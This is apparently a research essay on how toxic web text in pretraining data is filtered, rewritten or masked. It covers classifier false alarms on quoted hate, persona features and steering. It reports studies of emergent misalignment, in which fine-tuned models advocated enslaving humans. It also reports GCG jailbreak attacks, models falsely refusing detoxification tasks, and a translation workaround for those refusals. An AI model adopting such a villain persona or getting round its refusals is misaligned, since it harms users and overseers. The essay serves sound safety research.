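Most of HarmFormer's false alarms came from what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages. These pages report that one person or organisation said something hateful about another, without justifying it. Such a page contains the insult, the name of the targeted group and often a lot of violent vocabulary, so it has nearly all the features of a hateful page. The main difference is the attribution, which may be a single "he said" some distance from the quotation. The prompted classifier that supplied HarmFormer's training labels also made errors on these pages, so HarmFormer learned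 from labels that included these errors.

### Quoted hate and counterspeech

Counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful or false claims) causes the same difficulty in shorter texts. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at organisations that monitor online hate about moderation software, and the staff complained of this problem. The researchers then wrote 3,728 short test cases, in which each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one. One group quotes hate to denounce it, as in "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful."

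Perspective classified only 15.6% of these denouncements correctly, and two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, got 26.6% and 32.9% right. SiftNinja, a commercial product, got 79.8% right, but mostly because it flagged so little text; it detected just 9% of the hateful cases. On sentences such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", Perspective was correct only 3.8% of the time. On this evidence, the classifiers' output seems to have depended on hateful phrases and mostly not on the surrounding words that reversed their meaning.

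Larger language models have done better than those older systems. Gligorić and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of experts' rebuttals as hate speech, less than half Perspective's rate. When the researchers asked it directly to tell use from mention, it still mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals. Across rebuttals of hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of those it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of the others, so this confusion probably explains some of the false alarms.

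GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of those that didn't, perhaps because people quote the harshest phrases word for word. It wrongly flagged replies with blunt words such as "fake" or "lying" less often than subtle ones. A calm, scholarly rebuttal may therefore be more likely than an angry one to be flagged as harmful.

Better instructions can prevent many of these errors. Gligorić and colleagues explained the use-mention distinction in the prompt, added examples, and had GPT-4 reason step by step about whether the text used or mentioned the hateful language. The share of rebuttals wrongly flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

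Small models are still poor at telling the two apart. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three open models on the HateCheck sentences. The best of them overall, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, misjudged 93.75% of the counterspeech in the group the paper singled out as hardest. More detailed definitions of hate speech tended to increase its errors on harmless sentences that look hateful. These errors matter for training data because a developer with hundreds of millions of pages to sort will want the cheapest classifier that works.

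There is little evidence on the strongest current models. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. Their best simple word-based classifier labelled 93% of the sentences correctly, but it labelled both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model labelled every sentence correctly. However, they call that result an "author-model ceiling", which suggests that the model helped write the test, and all the sentences came from templates.

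Their main example also shows how uncertain the labels are. They pair "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong" with "She was called [SLUR]" and label the second sentence misogynistic. In English, at least, that sentence could just as well come from a newspaper report of the abuse.

### One slur in four places

Suppose that the same invented insult turns up in four documents. A word list would delete all of them.

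| Document | Text | Context a classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Typical [slur], late again. | Who wrote it, about whom, and whether both belong to the group |
| News report | A councillor resigned on Monday after he called a colleague a "typical [slur]". | The attribution, and enough of the article to see whether the writer approves |
| Court judgment | The defendant wrote, "Typical [slur], late again." We find that he wrote it out of hostility to her ethnic group. | The surrounding paragraphs, which show that a court is reciting evidence |
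| Reply | Typical [slur]? She was up all night with a sick kid. Take this down. | The post it answers, since it has no quotation marks |

The judgment and the news report are the easiest to classify, if the classifier is given enough of the text. HarmFormer takes at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so a long judgment won't fit. Doubling the limit from 512 tokens raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85, which suggests that more context helps a little.

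When a forum comment condemns an insult, the scraped page usually contains both, and a single label for the page will be wrong about one of them. Deleting the page loses the condemnation, while keeping it trains the model on the insult as well. A rewriter could change the insult and leave the condemnation alone, but only if the classifier labels passages within a page.

The post may be the hardest case, though it looks the simplest, because words that are abuse between strangers may be affectionate teasing between two friends from the targeted group. Some groups have reclaimed slurs against them as terms of solidarity. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to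 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers had given them definitions.

The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the newest, but better models may not solve this, because a scraped page often doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to the group. The survey asked the annotators to suppose that the author did. Defining which uses are allowed doesn't supply that information. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because it became more lenient towards derogatory posts as well.

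### What each kind of error costs

When a classifier misses a toxic page, the language model trains on that page as written. One such page among millions hardly matters, but HarmFormer's misses would be concentrated in hate and violence, where it fails to detect more than half of the toxic pages.

A developer who deletes flagged pages also deletes responsible discussions of harm that were flagged by mistake. A model would learn why a slur hurts people or what is wrong with a false claim from news reports, court judgments and rebuttals, and these are the pages that classifiers most often mistake for abuse. Deleting them could therefore reduce the model's understanding of hate speech as well as its exposure to it.

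False alarms also fall unevenly on the people the filter is supposed to protect. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect, and found that C4's word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity, and some of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on the remaining pages will work less well for these groups, though they did not train any models to check. Better classifiers can be uneven too. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the rebuttals defending Jewish people in Gligorić and colleagues' data, but under 1% of those defending migrants.

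Some false alarms do less damage when flagged pages are rewritten rather than removed. A rewriter that receives a court judgment by mistake may add a needless warning, but most of the content survives. A developer who rewrites can therefore flag more pages and miss fewer toxic ones. Rewriting helps less when the wrongly flagged page is in African American English, because a rewriter that turns it into standard explanatory prose keeps the topic but loses the voice, which in this case was worth keeping.

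Rewriting can also fail because the model refuses to do it. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hateful text. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, and when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Translating the English text into Chinese, having the model rewrite it in Chinese and translating the result back greatly reduced refusals. Without a workaround like this, the most toxic pages are the least likely to be rewritten, and the developer again has to choose between deleting them and leaving them unchanged.

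## What does a model copy from harmful text?

Some hateful pages will end up in the pretraining data unchanged. But a model trained on many abusive comments doesn't write abuse everywhere. It continues a chemistry lesson in the style of a textbook and a forum quarrel in the style of the people quarreling. According to one influential account, the model has learned both to imitate the voice of the abusive comments and to predict when that voice is likely to appear.

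### Guessing the author

Authors on the web contradict each other, but a single page mostly agrees with itself. Someone who has written one contemptuous sentence about immigrants will probably write another. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it picks up on what kind of person is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do this, at least partly and in some contexts. As a formula:

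P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) · P(text | a, prompt)

Here *a* runs over kinds of author. The first factor is the guess about who is writing, given the prompt, and the second is how such an author would continue the text. Hateful training text affects both factors, because it makes hateful authors more common and supplies examples of how they write.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations) could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state partway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the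 average for the first type of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The network learned to represent stance anyway. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

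In another experiment that Andreas reports, Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people often answer wrongly on the web. The share of true answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt included facts relevant to the questions, so the apparent author influenced which of its stored answers the model gave.

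Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same behaviour as role play. They compare a model to an improvising actor who keeps many characters open and narrows them down as the scene develops. A chatbot playing twenty questions, for example, doesn't choose an object at the start, so a user who regenerates its last reply may get a different object that fits all the earlier answers. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) likewise treats a model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters. On this view, a chatbot that starts threatening its user has taken on one of the characters its training text made available. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the threats reveal the model's real self, since a base model has no "true authentic voice".

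One objection is that the formula holds for any probability distribution, so it can't show that a model represents authors. A model might follow abuse with abuse merely because abusive words tend to occur near each other. Andreas concedes that the experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief and intention. He also quotes a model's story that no coherent author would write, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, although her mother "always made it for me when I was a child".

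The probes and interventions partly address this objection, because they locate something author-like inside a network and show that changing it changes the text. The following arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the objection holds. It assumes only that a model, by whatever mechanism, continues a prompt in each voice about as often as its training data did.

### How rewriting changes the odds

Suppose hateful authors wrote 20 of 1,000 documents on a topic, and each was 30 times as likely as any other author to use a certain hostile opening. By Bayes' rule, the hateful authors have a weight of 20 × 30 = 600 after that opening, against 980 for the rest. The probability that a document with that opening has a hateful author is therefore 600/1,580, or 38%, although hateful authors wrote only 2% of the documents.

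Suppose a developer reframes 16 of the 20 hateful documents, leaving four among 996 others. The probability falls to 120/1,116, or about 11%. If the developer deletes the 16 documents instead, it falls to 120/1,100, which is also about 11%. When hateful text is a small part of a topic, reframing it lowers the probability by almost the same amount as deleting it.

It makes a large difference when most of the text is hateful, as it may be for a conspiracy theory that few people outside the movement discuss. Suppose 90 of 100 documents are hateful and the developer again catches four-fifths of them, or 72. The table also includes a neutral opening that all the authors are equally likely to write.

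| Treatment of the 72 documents | Documents left | Hateful voice after a neutral opening | Hateful voice after the hostile opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 99.6% |
| Deletion | 28 | 64% | 98% |
| Reframing | 100 | 18% | 87% |

Deletion removes nearly all the documents on the topic, and most of those left are still hateful. After reframing, most documents on the topic explain the theory and say what is wrong with it, so a model asked an innocent question about the theory will usually answer as the writers of those documents would. If all 100 documents had been hateful and the developer had deleted every one, the model would have to imitate writers on neighbouring topics, and we can't use the formula to predict which ones.

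The last column is less encouraging, because the hateful voice stays well ahead even after reframing when the prompt itself is hostile. The same can happen on the first topic with a stronger prompt. After the developer had reframed 16 of the 20 documents, an opening 1,000 times more likely to come from hateful authors would restore their voice to 80%. Reframing changes what a model tends to write, but a few documents left unchanged and a prompt typical of hateful authors may be enough to bring the old voice back.

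These figures are invented, and they are based on the assumptions that every document is equally influential and that rewritten documents contain the hostile opening no more often than ordinary ones do. The second assumption is false if the rewriter quotes the opening.

### Harmless prompts and toxic continuations

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early measurements of this behaviour. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in two, and gave the first half as a prompt to GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and the researchers scored their toxicity with Perspective. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 82% to 90% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 60% for non-toxic prompts.

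If every prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations would mean that only about 3% of individual continuations were toxic.

Many of the prompts that scored as non-toxic also came from toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the prompts were. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be the first half of a toxic sentence. One of them, which ends "someone being an", contains no rude word, but most readers could predict roughly what comes next, as could the models.

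This fits the author-inference account, since a prompt can reveal its author's mood before the first insult. But it also fits the objection, because another prompt ends just after describing a woman as "full", and a model can complete that common vulgar idiom without inferring anything about the author.

CTRL accepts a label for the kind of text it should write. Given only the Wikipedia label, it produced markedly less toxic text than the other models did. When a non-toxic prompt was added, however, its chance of at least one toxic continuation was 44%, close to the 50% it had with a label for web text. Gehman and colleagues describe the two versions as the same model with different labels, so the result suggests that half a sentence from an angry web page influenced the output more than the label did. At one point they call the Wikipedia version a model trained on Wikipedia alone, but this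 conflicts with their own description and would make its toxicity hard to explain as imitation of its training text.

RealToxicityPrompts traced toxicity in GPT-2's output to its training data. About 4.3% of the training documents were toxic, and at least 4,000 had circulated on a banned white-nationalist forum. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 23% for non-toxic prompts, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. The model trained further on non-toxic documents could still produce toxic text, with a 59% chance of doing so after toxic prompts.

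All of these were base models, and the figures are now dated. Most people now use assistants whose post-training discourages them from simply continuing in the user's voice. The prompts have also been public for six years, so newer models may have trained on them. Researchers still use the test on base models to measure the effects of pretraining.

### Traits that researchers can turn up or down

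If a voice is partly separate from knowledge, it should be possible to find the voice in a model's activations and strengthen it without changing the subject. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this in *Persona Vectors*. The researcher starts from a written description of a trait and compares the model's average activations when it displays the trait with its average activations when it doesn't:

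v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The difference, v, is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This is called steering, and people can also use it against toxic language. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts such vectors for traits that include humour, flattery and evil, and defines an evil character as one "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". This definition describes a motive and an attitude, with no topic or technical content. So if a vector built from it works on many subjects, the model must represent the attitude somewhat separately from the subjects.

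Fine-tuning can also change a model's voice by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and advocated enslaving humans, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

The comparison groups matter more for rewriting. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. The harmful and educational versions both contained insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the model generalised from the sort of person who would write each version, and someone who silently hands a customer unsafe code is a worse sort of person than someone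 who writes it for a lesson. The educational version presumably still taught the model how to write insecure code. If so, it is a small example of reframing that changes the voice and leaves the technical content in place.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a representation of that sort of person inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced emergent misalignment by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so forgetting how to refuse can't be the whole explanation.

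They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and steered the original model with each. Ten had the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the models that had undergone the bad training. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

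The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, in a mild form at 25% bad health advice and 75% insecure code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and examined where the features came from. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned, compared with under 1% after good advice. Of 126 hand-picked features, 25 could cause misalignment through steering alone. Steering with one feature in Google's Gemma 3 raised the misalignment rate to 62%, and the model began to describe itself as a "harmful assistant". Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

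Vetter and colleagues looked for the text behind these features by running a million web documents through the models and examining those that activated each feature most. Many came from blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. They dealt with villains, manipulation and domination, and some were first-person accounts of abuse. Few developers would want to delete all of this, and a toxicity filter would miss a lot of it. A victim's account takes the opposite stance to an abuser's, which suggests that these features don't cleanly separate describing cruelty from endorsing it.

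When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, though, the models did not become coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same documents raised the rate to about 10%, with much less incoherence, while pairs written from random documents produced a rate of only 4% in the same model. One possible explanation they offer is that pretraining creates the misaligned character and the question-and-answer format attaches it to the assistant. If so, harmful web pages could teach a model to write as a villain, but it would seldom do so until later training brought out that behavior.

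This is less certain than the steering results. The million documents stood in for training sets that the companies have not published, and the researchers did not retrain without the villain stories to see whether the features disappeared. The misalignment rates come from only eight questions, with 30 answers to each, and another language model graded the answers. Critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of cut-offs. All these experiments fine-tuned or steered finished assistants, so they are only indirect evidence of what rewriting does in pretraining.

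### What happens inside quotation marks

Pretraining teaches a model to predict quoted words as well as the writer's own. Suppose a judge writes in a court judgment, *The defendant wrote, "Typical [slur], late again"*. To predict the next word, the model has to switch from the judge's voice to the defendant's at the opening quotation mark and back again at the closing one. Training on the judgment makes the insult more likely after "The defendant wrote" and an opening quotation mark, so a prompt that stops there can lead the model to produce the insult.

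The position of the frame also matters. The model learns a quoted insult in the context of the text before it, which includes an introduction such as "The defendant wrote" but not a condemnation that follows the quotation. The later condemnation usefully trains the model on what to write after an insult, but it doesn't change how the model learns the insult itself. A rewriter who wants a warning to affect how the model learns the quoted words should put it before them.

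In the earlier example of a topic with 20 hateful documents in 1,000, suppose the 16 rewritten ones quote the hostile opening as often as the originals used it, then explain what is wrong with it. If the prompt is the opening without its quotation marks, and their absence doesn't affect the model's predictions, the probability of the hateful voice is 120/1,580, or under 8%, and that of the explanatory voice is 30%. This is better than the 11% from rewriting without quotation, because the model has learned that this opening often leads to a rebuttal. But the opening is still as common in the training data as it was before any rewriting, and about 40% more common than if the rewriter had paraphrased it.

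There is some evidence that models do not keep quoted voices well separated from their own. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of their model versions to write at least one extremely toxic continuation. The innocuous prompts tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, though the researchers noticed this by reading and give no count. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature, which can make the whole model behave like a villain, is also the one most active on quotations from disreputable characters. Another of the ten features responds to sarcasm in reported speech.

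In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) added a racist or otherwise hateful sentence after the opening of each web document and measured the probability a model assigned to it. People then labelled a sample of the documents. Among those that made the hateful sentence most likely, 9.4% were harmful and 5.9% were exposition or replies to hate, compared with 0.7% and 0.8% of the rest. The model therefore seems to assign racist sentences a higher probability than usual after a discussion of racism. This may be because such discussions often quote racist sentences, but the shared vocabulary could explain the result equally well.

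A developer might avoid the problem by letting the model see the quoted words without training it to write them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested such a method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025). The simplest version sets the training loss to zero on risky words but leaves them in the context, so the model still uses them to predict what comes next. The researchers continued pretraining a small model on text that included toxic Reddit comments, with the loss set to zero on the toxic sentences. The resulting model wrote less toxic text than one trained normally on the same comments.

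The second experiment used invented authors and masked only their names. Before any training on these authors, the model answered 3.5% of questions fully correctly. After normal training, it answered 28% fully correctly and used a name in 34% of its answers. With masking, it answered 21% fully correctly and used a name in 4% of its answers. So the model trained with masking learned many of the facts but rarely wrote the names, even though the questions contained them.

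Masking the insult in the court judgment should work similarly, but this is conjecture, because Wang, Finlayson and colleagues masked toxic sentences and names rather than quotations. The developer would also have to find the quoted words first.

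## Does knowing about toxic language help a model avoid producing it?

Many developers delete toxic pages instead of masking the insults in them. But if a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it, deleting these pages could make post-training less effective.

### What deletion costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how removing toxic text from the training data affects a base model. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective, removed those above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest. They then measured how much toxic text each model wrote and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it identified toxic text.

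| Documents deleted from C4 | Data kept | Change in toxic generation | Change in identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Compared with training on all the data, the strictest filter halved the model's toxic generation and lowered its accuracy at identifying toxicity by about a twentieth. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, where accuracy on the last round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities that includes a lot of implicit hate, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. With the Pile, another large collection of text, the strictest filter lowered toxic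 generation by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%.

The strictest filter also deleted 39% of C4, but the Pile experiments suggest that having less training data was not the only reason the model became worse at identifying toxicity. Deleting all the biomedical papers, 15% of the Pile, lowered toxicity identification by 0.2%, while deleting the most toxic 9% lowered it by 1.0%.

Many developers would accept this exchange. The loss might look larger without the fine-tuning, since a model can recover some of what it missed from labelled examples. But Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation in base models, so we can't tell from their results which of these models would be least toxic after post-training.

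### Using a model's own recognition

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked whether a base model could use what it knew about toxicity to avoid it. They first tested whether models could recognize toxic text. After each text, they added a question, such as whether it contained a threat, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest was right 72.7% of the time on average across six attributes, and the largest version of Google's T5 was right 87.3% of the time. The researchers took the correct answers from Perspective API's ratings and used only the texts rated most and least likely to have each attribute, which made the test easier.

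Their method for avoiding toxicity doesn't ask the model that question, however. It runs the model twice, once on the prompt alone and once with a label in front, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more likely under the label are suspect, and the method lowers their probability:

new p(w) ∝ α · p(w | prompt), where Δ = p(w | prompt) − p(w | label, prompt)

Here α is 1 if Δ is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 4% after a prompt and 20% when a label for rude language is added. Then Δ is −0.16, and with λ = 10 the method multiplies the word's probability by about 0.2. A word that the label makes less likely keeps its probability, apart from a final rescaling.

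On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this reduced the largest GPT-2's share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 45.7% with λ = 10, and to 29.5% with λ = 100. The stronger setting made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. For comparison, forbidding 403 words reduced the share to 44.5%, and further training on 10,000 non-toxic documents reduced it to 51.5%.

The method depends on the model being able to write abuse when given a label for it, because otherwise there would be no difference to subtract. It is therefore evidence that a model's capability to write abuse can help lower its propensity to do so, but only indirect evidence that recognizing abuse can. The method failed on a prompt from a news item in which a police report quotes a man threatening a mother. With λ = 10, the model completed the threat exactly as before, probably because the quotation already made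 the threat so likely that the label barely raised its probability.

Schick and colleagues suggested that exposure to biased text makes the method work better. They based this on a test of social stereotypes where the ideal score is 50%. RoBERTa, whose training data probably contained more biased text than the two BERT models' data, improved by 6.7 points, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 for the BERT models. But RoBERTa had more room to improve because it started with a worse score, 65.5%. It finished at 58.8%, still worse than either BERT model.

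### What preference training leaves behind

Developers now rely more on training that changes the model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other while discouraging large departures from the original model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at what this does inside a medium-sized GPT-2. They first trained a linear probe that could tell toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy, which gave them a direction in the model's activations that stood for toxicity. They then looked for neurons that push the activations in that direction. In each feed-forward layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in these models, the output is a sum over neurons:

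output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

A neuron activates to the extent that the incoming activations x match its key kᵢ, as determined by a fixed function g. It then adds its value vᵢ, which makes certain words more likely. One neuron's value made swear words more likely, and another's did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so that they no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

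Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account too simple. In four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them towards it, so toxicity fell overall. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity pointed in the opposite direction to it, and DPO had made these more active.

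Yang and colleagues also found the neurons' values almost unchanged after DPO, so their correction concerns how DPO steers a model away from toxic text and gives no reason to think that it erases what the model learned from such text. They imitated DPO without any training by adjusting neurons according to their alignment with the toxicity direction. If post-training works along a direction that pretraining has already formed, it might work better when that direction is clearer.

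### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, citing the work of Lee and colleagues as an inspiration. They reasoned that since post-training doesn't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge. They compare a model to a speaker who causes offence without realising it, because a remark can offend in so many ways.

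Their explanation relies on what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. If the directions for toxicity and football had an overlap of 0.8, steering a model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units along the football direction, and it might start writing nonsense about football.

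Li and colleagues tested whether rare features become more entangled by training tiny networks on 12 artificial features, with activations of only four dimensions. With that many features in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The common features averaged about 0.8. A rare feature was more entangled, but its entanglement fell towards that average as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, if a model was trained on little abusive text, its toxicity direction should be entangled with unrelated subjects.

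They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, which served as clean text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that they made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. Keeping the amount of clean text constant avoids the main weakness of the deletion experiments, in which the filtered models also had less training data. The researchers trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

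The model with 25% 4chan text represented toxicity somewhat more clearly. Linear probes detected toxic statements more accurately from its attention heads (the components that move information between words) than from the clean model's. The average gain was only about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. But more of its heads were highly accurate, which matters because the steering method alters only the best 30. The researchers measured entanglement itself only in the tiny networks, so the claim that 4chan text reduced it in Olmo is an inference.

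The table compares the clean model with the 10% model after different treatments. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
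| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The gap was large for steering and DPO but small for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Supervised fine-tuning removed little more than the toxicity that the 4chan posts had added.

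### The price of steering

Steering the model harder makes its writing less toxic but also worse in general. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 2.62 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 7% on (geometric) average, while 3.23 means about 4%. The lowest toxicity score in the table, 2.6, therefore comes from a model that has become much worse at predicting text.

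Steering of a given strength also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so it is fairer to compare the two at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still much less toxic. It scored 8.2 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.8 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same comparison gives 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one, so the advantage disappears, although the 4chan model remains modestly less toxic there under weak steering. The DPO results are more persuasive, because the two models had nearly the same loss and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests.

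Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The 15-prompt difference could easily be due to chance, and a model whose writing has deteriorated so much may fail to give a harmful answer just because it writes poorly. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

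More toxic text did not always help. Once 4chan posts exceeded 10% of the data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest, at 26.9, with 15% 4chan text and rose to 29.3 with 20%. The best proportion presumably depends on the size of the model and on how toxic the added text is.

### Is recognition the reason?

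These results show that toxic pretraining text made a small model easier to detoxify, but they are weaker evidence about why. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as 4chan's share rose to 25%, but steering worked less well above 10%. If better recognition were the whole explanation, steering should have kept improving too. The probing experiments also compared the clean model with the 25% model, not the 10% model that gave the best results.

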